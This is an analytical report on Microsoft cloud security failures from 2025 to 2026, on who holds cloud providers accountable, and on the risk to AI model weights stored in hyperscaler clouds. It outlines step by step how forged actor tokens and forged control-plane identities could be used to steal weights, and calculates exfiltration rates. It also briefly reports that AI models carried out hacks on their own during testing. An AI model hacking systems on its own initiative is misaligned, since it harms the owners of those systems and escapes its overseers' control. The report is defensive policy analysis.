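The flaw involved actor tokens, which Microsoft's services used internally to act for a user. For example, when Exchange Online needed something from another service on the official's behalf, it could present an actor token and name her as the user. These tokens were valid for 24 hours, and nobody could cancel them sooner. They also bypassed organisations' sign-in rules, such as a requirement for multifactor authentication.

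The missing check was in Azure AD Graph, an old interface for reading and changing a tenant's users, groups and settings. An attacker could have used it against the official's agency as follows:

1. He sets up a tenant of his own and requests an actor token there. The token is real, and Microsoft has signed it.
2. He writes a second token that names the agency's tenant and one of its users, and puts the actor token inside it. The outer token needs no signature.
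3. He sends both to Azure AD Graph, which verifies the signature on the actor token but doesn't check that it came from the agency's tenant.
4. The interface treats him as the user he named.

The attacker would have needed the agency's tenant identifier, which is public, and an internal number for the user. Mollema showed that an attacker could guess these numbers or collect them from tenants where the agency's staff had guest accounts. An attacker who named one of the agency's top administrators could have created new accounts, given himself permissions, and reached the agency's email and files.

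The Azure AD Graph flaw closely resembles the 2023 flaw in Exchange Online. Both services confirmed Microsoft's signature without checking whether it was valid for that purpose. Exchange Online did not check which identity system the key belonged to, and Azure AD Graph did not check which customer the token belonged to.

In one respect the 2025 flaw was worse than the one Storm-0558 exploited, because an attacker didn't have to steal a key. The victim's logs would have recorded changes to the tenant, but not requests for actor tokens or data read through the old interface. The State Department's log of mailbox access could have helped only once the attacker started reading mail.

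Microsoft handled this flaw much better than the earlier forgery. Mollema reported it on 14 July, and Microsoft fixed it within three days. In August, Microsoft stopped applications from requesting actor tokens for Azure AD Graph, and in September it disclosed the flaw with the highest possible severity score. Customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it found no sign in its records that anyone had abused the flaw. No public evidence contradicts this, but outsiders again have to rely on Microsoft's logs.

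The flaw also shows the limits of the programme's figures. Three months before Mollema's report, Microsoft announced that its standard library was checking 90 per cent of Entra ID tokens in its own applications. Microsoft had been trying to retire the Azure AD Graph interface for years. Since the report, it has been reducing the number of applications with very broad privileges, and in November 2025 it described that work as 78 per cent complete.

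### The SharePoint attacks

The same month, hackers broke into organisations around the world through SharePoint Server, the version that customers run on their own machines. The attacks did not affect SharePoint Online, the cloud version.

A researcher from the Vietnamese company Viettel had demonstrated the original flaws at a hacking contest in Berlin in May. Microsoft released incomplete patches on 8 July, and attackers found ways around them. The Dutch company Eye Security noticed the attacks on 18 July and soon counted more than 400 compromised systems. One victim was the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, though the Energy Department said the effect was minimal. Microsoft attributed attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and to Storm-2603, a group it believed to be based in China. Storm-2603 also used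 the flaws to spread ransomware.

The hackers often stole the server's machine keys, the secrets SharePoint uses to check that it produced a piece of data itself. With those keys, they could sign malicious data that the server would accept even after its owner had installed the new patches, so customers had to replace the keys as well.

This failure differed from the 2023 breaches because the stolen keys belonged to individual customers' servers. Each key opened only one organisation's systems, and Microsoft couldn't replace the keys for everyone. The case is weak evidence about how Microsoft protects its own sign-in systems. It is better evidence about the quality of Microsoft's patches, since customers who had promptly installed the first ones were still exposed.

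### Engineers in China

On 15 July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had been using engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they told American "digital escorts" with security clearances what to do, and the escorts entered the commands. Many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, so they couldn't reliably tell a repair from sabotage. The arrangement had been running for nearly a decade.

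Three days later, Microsoft said that engineers in China would no longer provide technical help for the department's cloud. ProPublica reported no case of an engineer abusing the arrangement, and Microsoft said its staff and contractors had followed government requirements.

This case reflects the kind of judgement the Board's report described, although no software failed and neither Storm-0558 nor Midnight Blizzard needed an insider. Microsoft kept a cheap and convenient arrangement whose main safeguard depended on people who often couldn't do the checking, much as it had kept an old key in service because replacing it was risky. The practice continued for more than a year after Microsoft expanded the Secure Future Initiative. The programme's reviewers either missed it or accepted it, and Microsoft changed it only after reporters asked about it. Because defence work has special rules about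 who may handle data, the case is weaker evidence about security for ordinary customers.

### The attacks on Norwegian energy companies

In November 2026, customers again discovered a serious flaw in Microsoft's cloud when attackers exploited it. The flaw was in Azure API Management, a gateway that controls how programs reach an organisation's other systems. *Norway says hackers exploited Microsoft security flaw to attack energy firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Norwegian energy sector found the flaw, with the oil and gas company Equinor playing a key role.

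The gateway is valuable to an attacker because it often holds passwords and other credentials for the systems behind it. Suppose the official's agency uses it to connect a public website to a database of benefit claims. The gateway stores the database password so it can fetch each claim. An attacker who reads that password may be able to access the database directly.

The Hacker News' *CISA Warns of 3 Critical PingIDM and Azure API Management Flaws* (2026) describes a flaw in the older "Classic" versions of Azure API Management, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. An attacker could send specially written requests and carry out administrative operations, including on stored secrets, without logging in.

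Equinor detected an attack on 17 November and fully contained it three days later. The attack disrupted some internal services but not oil and gas production, and the company found no sign that anyone had stolen or altered data. The electricity producer Skagerak Energi reported a separate attack on 18 November, which did not affect its operations. Microsoft identified the flaw the same day and closed it the next day. Norway's National Security Authority said the flaw had affected organisations in several sectors, in Norway and abroad, but that it was unclear how widely hackers had used it. Nobody has publicly identified the hackers.

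Microsoft fixed the flaw quickly, but the fix did not invalidate credentials that had already been stolen. Customers had to replace those themselves, so they needed prompt, clear notice. Microsoft notified affected customers privately, then published general guidance on replacing credentials on 21 November. Antoniuk reports that this guidance did not explicitly acknowledge the flaw. Four days later, *Microsoft remediates Azure flaw following attacks against Norwegian energy giants* (Jones, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed the fix. Microsoft published an advisory in the week of 30 November, and CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 4 December.

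Microsoft's advice to customers also changed. *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers' secrets* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the private notice said the flaw could allow access if a customer had not followed Microsoft's "documented security best practices". Those at risk included customers who kept secrets in the gateway instead of in Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's separate service for storing them. The later advisory told customers with exposed gateways to also replace any Key Vault secrets the gateway used. Customers who had used Key Vault, as Microsoft recommended, could have wrongly concluded from the first notice that those secrets were safe. Norway's authority gave simpler and safer advice from the start, telling all users of the service to assume that hackers had their secrets and to replace them all.

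This failure broadly resembles the 2023 breach in that an old part of the cloud allowed something it should have refused, and a customer noticed the attack before Microsoft did. But the hackers didn't forge tokens or steal a Microsoft signing key, and Microsoft hasn't published enough detail to show whether the underlying mistake was similar. The reported harm is also much smaller than the loss of government email in 2023, although it may be too early to know.

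### What these incidents can show

The table compares the four cases on points that depend less on how many people are looking for flaws.

| Case | Who noticed first | How fast Microsoft acted | Known abuse | Likeness to the 2023 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | An outside researcher | Three days after his report | None | Close: a missing check on where a token came from |
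| SharePoint Server, 2025 | A researcher found the original flaws; a security company spotted the attacks | About two months for the first, incomplete patches | Hundreds of compromised systems | Slight: stolen keys, but from customers' own servers |
| Engineers in China, 2025 | Reporters | Three days after publication | None | Indirect: a known risk that Microsoft accepted |
| Azure API Management, 2026 | A customer under attack | One day after Microsoft identified the flaw | Attacks in Norway and elsewhere | Partial: an old service that allowed too much |

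Four incidents in 16 months don't prove that Microsoft's security is getting worse or is worse than its rivals'. Microsoft makes more widely used business software than almost anyone, so it has more places for a flaw to appear and more attackers looking for one. Researchers and reporters have also watched it especially closely since 2023. Nobody has compiled a comparable record for Amazon and Google.

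Counting vulnerabilities is even less informative, because a company can shorten its list by disclosing less. Microsoft published 1,096 between January and November 2025, and its own researchers had found more than 48 per cent of them. It has also started publishing flaws in its cloud that customers don't need to do anything about, 53 of them in that period.

AI makes such counts even harder to interpret. Microsoft has built a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, identity settings and network together, and its engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the system's findings. Suppose a product has 1,000 flaws and people find 50 a year. If AI raises that to 200, the product's record looks four times worse, even though the product becomes safer as Microsoft fixes them. Attackers can use the same kind of tool, so the gain depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly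 Microsoft fixes it. In November 2025, Microsoft was meeting its shortened deadlines for cloud vulnerabilities 72 per cent of the time, about the same as in April, though it had widened the range of flaws it counted.

Greater scrutiny can explain why Mollema found the missing check in Entra ID, but not why the check was still missing two years after Storm-0558 had shown how dangerous that kind of mistake was. After 2023, Microsoft had good reason to test whether every service that accepted its tokens verified where they came from. Azure AD Graph, an old interface with access to every customer's directory, should have been among the first services tested. By July 2025, Microsoft had either not reached it or had looked and missed the problem.

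The record on detection is also mixed. Microsoft has added more than 350 new alerts for suspicious activity since the programme began, and Microsoft itself detected Midnight Blizzard in 2024. But it did not raise the first public alarm in any of these four cases, and in Norway a customer was already dealing with an attack. Because these cases all became public, they may leave out intrusions that Microsoft caught early and never announced. Publishing those intrusions too, along with how long each intruder spent inside, would give customers a much better way to judge the programme than the number of tenants it has deleted.

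## Who holds cloud providers to account after such a breach?

The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest to holding cloud providers to account, but it lost its outside members in January 2025 and no US body has clearly taken over its work. Securities regulators, federal buyers and Congress can each put some pressure on a provider. The European Union has stronger powers, at least in law.

### The end of the Board

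On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. His memo did not name the Board, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, but the order covered it. Huffman cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and told the departing members they were welcome to reapply, according to Gizmodo.

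Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Trump had dismissed all 15 members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that only the non-government members had been removed. The second account fits the Board's structure better, because its federal members represented their agencies. Ending the memberships probably saved little money, since the members were unpaid.

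Cybersecurity Dive reports that in late 2024 the Board had started to investigate how Salt Typhoon, a group backed by the Chinese state, hacked nine US telecommunications companies. That review was unfinished when the Board's members were dismissed. Congressman Bennie Thompson said the dismissals might delay it and accused Trump of trying to "stack the CSRB with loyalists", according to Kowatek's *Trump admin fires security board investigating Chinese hack of large ISPs*. Steven Bellovin similarly predicted in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the new committees would tell the department what Trump wanted to hear.

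Both men expected the administration to refill the seats, but it does not seem to have done so. No Salt Typhoon report seems to have appeared either, so the outcome seems worse than the delay Thompson worried about.

Despite its limits, the Board got results by asking questions in writing and publishing the answers. It pressed Microsoft until the company corrected its account of the key theft. No customer had the standing to do the same.

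### Bills for a new board

Members of Congress proposed at least two replacements in the autumn of 2026. In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, members of both parties proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

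Neither Storm-0558 nor Midnight Blizzard is known to have used AI in these intrusions, so a new board with a remit limited to AI-driven attacks might have had no reason to examine either breach.

Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it, though their prospects may then be better. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Thompson is likely to chair the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

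Congress has also been slow to act on the Salt Typhoon hacks. Starks (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* that nearly two years after the hacks came to light, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill to have government and industry write voluntary security practices for telecommunications companies.

### What the government did with the Board's recommendations

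Nine of the Board's 25 recommendations depended largely on government agencies or other outside bodies. Several concern FedRAMP, the scheme through which the US government approves cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP takes many of its requirements from a catalogue of security controls kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so if the catalogue omits a control, FedRAMP may not require it of providers.

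| Recommendation | What the Board asked for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | CISA checks each year which practices the major providers use, and publishes the results | Apparently not carried out |
| 8 | NIST's catalogue covers the risks to cloud sign-in systems | Partly carried out, mostly before the Board reported |
| 14 | Providers report all suspected state intrusions, and the government considers requiring it by contract | Partly: Microsoft accepted it, but a general contract rule was only a proposal |
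| 17 | Providers publish all their cloud flaws under public CVE numbers | Partly carried out |
| 21 | FedRAMP regularly re-examines old approvals | Unclear |
| 22 | FedRAMP gets a technical advisory group | Carried out in 2024 |
| 23 | FedRAMP can hold special reviews of high-impact services | Partly: it gained a similar power |
| 24 | FedRAMP requires free logs of access to sensitive data | Unclear |
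| 25 | NIST keeps updating its controls between full editions | Carried out |

Recommendation 7 would have been the most useful to customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted CISA to publish which of the Board's suggested defences each provider used and to name any company that refused to answer. Customers might then have learned whether Outlook Web Access now looks up each token, which Microsoft's progress reports leave unclear. CISA seems never to have published such a review. Starks reports that the agency has since lost nearly a third of its staff but is now trying to hire again.

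In November 2023, before the Board reported, NIST added a control for identity providers (sign-in systems) to its catalogue of security controls, with further provisions on protecting keys and on verifying and managing tokens. These closely match what went wrong at Microsoft, but NIST let organisations put off adopting them until the catalogue's next full edition. In August 2025, NIST revised the catalogue again between editions, as the Board had encouraged in recommendation 25, but the changes mainly concerned software updates.

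Cloud providers often did not publish flaws they could fix without customers' help. The Board objected that this kept customers from judging how risky a service was. In June 2024, Microsoft said it would start issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws of this kind, and Google made a similar commitment that November. The Board had asked for all such flaws to be included, but both policies cover only those the provider itself judges critical.

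FedRAMP's advisory group began work in 2024. That July, the White House budget office provided for "red team" tests of approved services, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. These tests are close to the special reviews in recommendation 23, but there is no public sign that FedRAMP has used them to examine Microsoft's sign-in system. In March 2025, FedRAMP began an overhaul intended mainly to approve services faster through automated checks. Automation could also make it easier to re-examine old approvals, as the Board wanted, but it is better suited to detecting that a key is past its rotation date than to finding out why managers stopped rotating it.

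### What regulators and Congress can compel

US securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The requirement took effect in December 2023, so it covered Midnight Blizzard but not Storm-0558. Customers learn little from it about an intrusion that harms them without hurting the share price.

The Securities and Exchange Commission can also penalise companies that mislead investors. In October 2024, it fined four companies for playing down how much the SolarWinds campaign had affected them. The largest fine was $4 million, and a fine of that size would hardly affect Microsoft. The commission also sued SolarWinds, but a judge threw out most of the case and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025.

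A 2022 law on incident reporting would be more useful to investigators. It requires companies in critical sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours and allows CISA to subpoena a company it believes has failed to report. In 2023, Microsoft delayed contacting CISA because it didn't yet understand the intrusion, and a deadline would have removed that choice. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA has postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026 at the earliest. The law also keeps the reports largely confidential, so they can't replace a public investigation.

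The Board's Recommendation 14 calls for providers to report every suspected state intrusion into their infrastructure or corporate systems, however small. A rule the government proposed in October 2023 would have written part of this into contracts by requiring federal contractors to report incidents within eight hours.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some lawsuits when they voluntarily share details of threats with each other and the government. It was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and Starks identifies Senator Rand Paul as the biggest obstacle to renewing it.

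Congress has the broadest powers, since it can subpoena documents, question executives under oath and change the law. At its 2024 hearing, Microsoft's president publicly accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. But attention in Congress has shifted to AI companies. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that House Democrats plan to investigate these companies after AI models carried out hacks on their own during testing, and that Republicans complain the government isn't enforcing existing laws. One House bill would have the Government Accountability Office audit the security of AI model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That audit could raise questions about the clouds that store the weights.

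European law gives regulators more direct power over cloud providers:

| EU law | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive | Security measures, a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72; fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Depends on national laws, which several countries passed late |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Inspections of the technology suppliers that banks and insurers depend on most, and daily penalties for those that don't cooperate | Covers services to the financial sector only |
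| Data Act | Help for customers who want to switch providers, and no switching charges from 12 January 2027 | Doesn't cover the customer's own costs of moving |

The maximum fine under NIS2, two per cent of annual revenue, would be substantial even for Microsoft. On its revenue of about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, that would be $5.6 billion. A regulator would be unlikely to impose anything close to the maximum for a first failure, but the possibility of a large fine gives a provider's managers a reason to answer the regulator's questions.

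The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closest to the yearly checks that the Board wanted from CISA. In November 2025, EU supervisors put the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on the list of suppliers they oversee under the act. They can inspect these companies without waiting for a breach. The act doesn't directly protect US government departments, but they may benefit if a provider makes the same fixes everywhere.

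### Why procurement is a weak lever

Although the US government is one of the world's largest buyers of software, it has limited power to insist on better security from Microsoft. A buyer's main threat is to leave, and most agencies can't easily do that.

Suppose the official's agency would have to spend $25 million to move from Microsoft to a rival, which would cover transferring old mail and files, rebuilding the programs that depend on Entra ID and retraining staff. If the agency expects the rival's better security to save it $1 million a year in losses from breaches, the move would take 25 years to pay for itself. These figures are invented, but any supplier can do a similar calculation for its own customers to judge how serious a threat to leave is.

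FedRAMP has the same problem on a larger scale. It could in principle withdraw its approval of Exchange Online, but agencies across the government would then have to find new email systems. Microsoft knows FedRAMP is very unlikely to withdraw approval over an old signing key.

Microsoft's sales strategy made agencies more dependent on the company. ProPublica reported in November 2024 that Microsoft had offered agencies its premium security products free for a limited period, and that former employees said it expected agencies to pay for them afterwards because switching would be so expensive. The products did give agencies better protection, and the State Department detected Storm-0558, which had stolen a Microsoft key, using a log included in the same premium licence.

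Some of Microsoft's competitors want the government to buy from more than one supplier. Project DISCO's *Revising the Cyber Monoculture Risk*, published by a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, used the Board's report to reopen the debate about relying on one supplier. These companies would gain from the change, but relying on one supplier is a real risk. Using several limits what an attacker can reach with one stolen key, and it makes an agency's threat to leave a supplier more believable. But it also gives the agency more sign-in systems to maintain, and Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through a neglected one.

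Smaller demands are probably more effective than threatening to leave. An agency can require free logs, prompt incident reports or an outside audit as a condition of renewing its contract, and a provider may well agree because each costs far less than the contract is worth. Congress can write such conditions into law. The Senate's defence bill, for example, would require a list of components for every AI product sold to the Defense Department, according to Starks.

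### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed voluntary safety commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The one-page text has no deadlines or penalties.

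In October, the administration's AI task force told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In December, the six companies agreed to deadlines, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

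Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed it, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the same six companies for the December meeting: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Google is therefore the only one of the three largest cloud providers to have made these commitments.

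Even Google's commitments are about the safety of its AI models, and the published list doesn't mention signing keys or customers' email. An auditor working for Anthropic or OpenAI could ask how the company protects its model weights, but the accord gives that auditor no right to inspect the sign-in systems of a cloud provider that hasn't signed. The White House is considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A binding accord would close this gap only if it also applied to companies that host other companies' models.

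## What do the breaches mean for AI model weights held in a hyperscaler's cloud?

The breaches give AI companies good reason not to rely solely on a cloud provider's sign-in system to protect their model weights from a foreign state. They are weaker evidence about whether a thief could copy the weights, because both groups were after email and weights usually have further protections. AI companies and their hosts keep most details of those protections secret.

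Microsoft's accounts of the two breaches don't describe any theft of model weights. The company concluded that Storm-0558 took only email. In January 2024 it said it had no evidence that Midnight Blizzard had reached its AI systems, and its March update didn't mention those systems. Microsoft's cloud was already running OpenAI's models at the time.

### Who hosts whose models

Hyperscalers are the few companies that run computing for others at global scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had deals with all three.

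Microsoft is still OpenAI's primary cloud partner under terms that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, but OpenAI can now serve its products from any cloud. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud, and in February 2026 it said it planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. A later amendment to the IPO filing added about $10 billion for Microsoft and Google, according to Seyfferth (2026) in *Anthropic zahlt Microsoft und Google 10 Mrd. Dollar mehr für Cloud*. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $895 billion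 and counts SpaceX among its three largest suppliers. These sums are for future capacity, some of it not yet built, so they don't measure how many copies of a model each host holds today.

Much of this capacity is for models in development. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026, and research accounted for most of the rest, according to Downing's (2026) *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Rented machines therefore probably also hold unreleased models, which may be more valuable to a spy than released ones.

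Neither company publishes a list of where its weights are. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, inferred from the regions where customers can use Claude that Anthropic's weights are in a large number of Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres (Habryka, 2025, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*). The inference is sound, since a machine has to load a model's weights to run it. The number of places is growing. EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports that Amazon and Anthropic announced on 1 December 2026 that customers will be able to run Claude on Amazon-operated machines inside their own buildings. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some developers still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become rarer.

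Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's models themselves. The agreement OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025 gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including their architecture, weights and the code that runs them. It had separate rights to OpenAI's confidential development methods and to models intended only for internal use. These research rights were to end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. The April 2026 agreement kept the licence for models and products but made it non-exclusive. The April announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has a claim to OpenAI's internal models.

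A licence makes it more likely that Microsoft's engineers handle OpenAI's weights and code, rather than Microsoft only storing them in its data centres. It doesn't establish where the copies are or which employees can open them.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The usual benchmark for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research institute RAND (2024). It sorts attacks into five categories by the attacker's resources and skill, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop the matching category and those below it.

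| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication on accounts with sensitive access, least privilege, a log of access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys for staff, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, machines not shared with other organisations, no direct reading of the weights even by authorised staff |
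| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Physically separate storage, encrypted memory during use, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, supervised access for everyone |

RAND's experts broadly agreed about the lower security levels but not the upper ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to define SL5 requirements for AI data centres.

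RAND's categories describe operations, so one intelligence service can fall into several. Storm-0558's intrusion probably belongs in the fourth category. RAND thinks only very well-resourced attackers can usually steal a secret that undermines a whole sign-in protocol, and the group also knew how to exploit a missing check in Exchange Online. However, the group used servers that Microsoft recognised, and the State Department caught it with a log it could not avoid. This looks more like skilled routine espionage than one of a state's few top-priority operations, though even those can fail.

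Midnight Blizzard is harder to categorize. A major intelligence service ran the operation, hid its traffic well and kept going after Microsoft discovered it, which suggests the fourth category. But the attackers got in through a weak password on an account without multifactor authentication, which a competent hacker in the second category could also have done. RAND asks for multifactor authentication on sensitive accounts at SL1. Microsoft may not have considered the test account sensitive, but its link to the corporate tenant made it so.

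A host can therefore have SL4 defences in one place and fail at SL1 in another. RAND similarly warns that extra investment against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for gaps in defences against another.

RAND also doubts that standard cloud service can meet SL4, its fourth security level, because the weights have to sit on separate machines with very few outside connections. It thinks a more specialised service might. SL4 includes controls equivalent to FedRAMP's strictest tier, but certification is an imperfect guide because the Cyber Safety Review Board found that federal requirements didn't consistently include sound handling of signing keys.

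### How slowly could a thief copy a model?

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, which is about 3.63 million seconds. To copy the model evenly over that time, a thief would need:

8 trillion bits ÷ 3.63 million seconds ≈ 2.2 million bits per second

That is 2.2 megabits per second, less than a typical high-definition film stream. A busy data centre constantly sends out far more, so an alarm triggered only by large transfers could easily miss it.

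A thief might not need to steal the whole terabyte. RAND notes that models still work decently when each parameter is cut to four bits, and that in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | Rate needed over six weeks | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 1 terabyte | 2.2 megabits per second | 13 minutes |
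| A four-bit version | 500 gigabytes | 1.1 megabits per second | 7 minutes |
| A quarter of the four-bit version | 125 gigabytes | 0.28 megabits per second | 100 seconds |

The last column matters as much as the third. A thief copies slowly only to avoid notice, and if nobody is monitoring or limiting the connection, copying all the weights can take only minutes. A host has to be able to catch both slow and fast theft.

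The calculation leaves out the difficulty of getting to readable weights. Storm-0558 spent its six weeks inside mailboxes, and nothing in the public record suggests that the group could have kept access to a weight server for as long. Defenders can also detect a slow copy by its destination. If a server that normally sends short answers to customers opens a steady connection to an unknown address, that is suspicious even when the volume is low.

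A careless mistake can also do more damage than a patient attacker. RAND cites a 2023 case in which an Azure access token with overly broad permissions publicly exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's internal data, 38 times the size of the model in this example. The data included disk backups and passwords.

At SL4, RAND suggests capping all data leaving the place where the weights are kept, for example at 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. For a 1-terabyte model, the cap would be 50 gigabytes a year, so a full copy would take 20 years to send out. A four-bit copy, at a quarter of the size, would take five years, which is why RAND recommends calculating the cap as though the model were at least ten times smaller.

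Such a cap would be very hard to apply to a popular chatbot. A yearly limit of 50 gigabytes averages about 1,600 bytes a second, enough for eight simultaneous users if each receives 200 bytes of text a second. Some of RAND's experts called limits incredibly useful, while others called them ineffective and too harmful to legitimate use. Caps seem to make sense for stored copies and research machines, but a public service seems to need a different safeguard, such as a program that can send out only the model's answers.

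### A forged identity on the control plane

An AI company's staff manage their rented machines through the control plane, the cloud systems that create and configure machines, storage and permissions. The control plane uses signed tokens or signed requests to verify who sent each command.

Suppose an AI company stores its weights in a cloud that trusts tokens from one identity provider. A thief with that provider's signing key might proceed like this:

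1. He forges a token that names one of the company's engineers.
2. He uses it to start a new machine and give that machine permission to read the weights.
3. The machine requests the weights, and the storage service decrypts them automatically because the machine has permission.
4. The machine sends them out at 2.2 megabits per second.

Storm-0558 demonstrated the first step, against a mail service, but the other three are inferences. Wiz argued that a stolen key from an identity provider such as Microsoft, Google or Okta can give "immediate single hop access to everything", including cloud accounts. However, its list of what the 2016 Microsoft key could open did not include Azure's control plane. The Entra ID flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema reported in 2025 came closer, since it could have made an attacker an administrator of a customer's tenant, but nobody is known to have used it.

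A thief could not directly use a key stolen from Microsoft to forge a request to Amazon's cloud, where customers sign requests with their own secrets. But if a company's staff sign in to several clouds through one identity provider, a thief who can forge identities at that provider might get into all of those clouds.

Customer-held keys would make this attack harder. The AI company encrypts the weights with a key it keeps outside the cloud, so a thief who copies the stored files gets unreadable data. But the model can't run while encrypted, so some system has to send the key to the machines that run it. If that system accepts the same forged tokens, the thief can use them to get the key.

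Confidential computing, which Microsoft now uses for most of its own token-signing machines, closes that gap. It keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs. The processor proves to the key system which program it is running, and the key system releases the key only to an approved program, so a forged identity isn't enough to get the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology for AI chips not yet ready for production.

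### Secrets and designs in corporate email

The Midnight Blizzard breach showed that a provider's email can contain working credentials for its customers' systems. The hackers used one set to enter a Veterans Affairs test environment for only a second. It is unknown whether any AI company had sent Microsoft credentials that could help an attacker reach its weights. The worry is reasonable because companies that rent thousands of machines must often ask their host for technical help, and people paste passwords into such messages.

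A stolen password would be most dangerous if it opened the system that hands out decryption keys. Confidential computing would still protect the weights unless the password also let the thief change the list of approved programs. A simpler protection is to use credentials that expire within hours, so that any the thief finds in old mail no longer work.

Email can also reveal methods that make a model better or cheaper to train, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers. Unlike weights, these methods can't be secured as a single file, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and someone can give one away in a brief conversation. Neither intrusion is known to have exposed an AI company's methods, but Midnight Blizzard read the mail of senior leaders at Microsoft, which was OpenAI's closest partner. Those mailboxes very likely contained something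 about OpenAI's plans, though they may well have contained no technical detail.

None of the three protections helps much here. Limits on outgoing data are useless against thefts this small. In one of RAND's examples, researchers could take 400 kilobytes an hour out of a secure environment. At that rate, a thief would need 285 years to copy a 1-terabyte model but only 27 seconds to copy a one-page summary of how to train it.

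### Stolen source code

Microsoft has not said which repositories Midnight Blizzard reached or whether the hackers copied anything, so what they could do with the code is inference. One plausible danger is that the code contains secrets. RAND cites a finding that 5.5 in every 1,000 changes uploaded to the code-sharing site GitHub include an unprotected password, key or similar item. A host can search for these and replace them once it knows which code the thief has seen. Another plausible danger is that a thief studies the code, finds a flaw in the program that loads weights, and may be able to use it to steal them.

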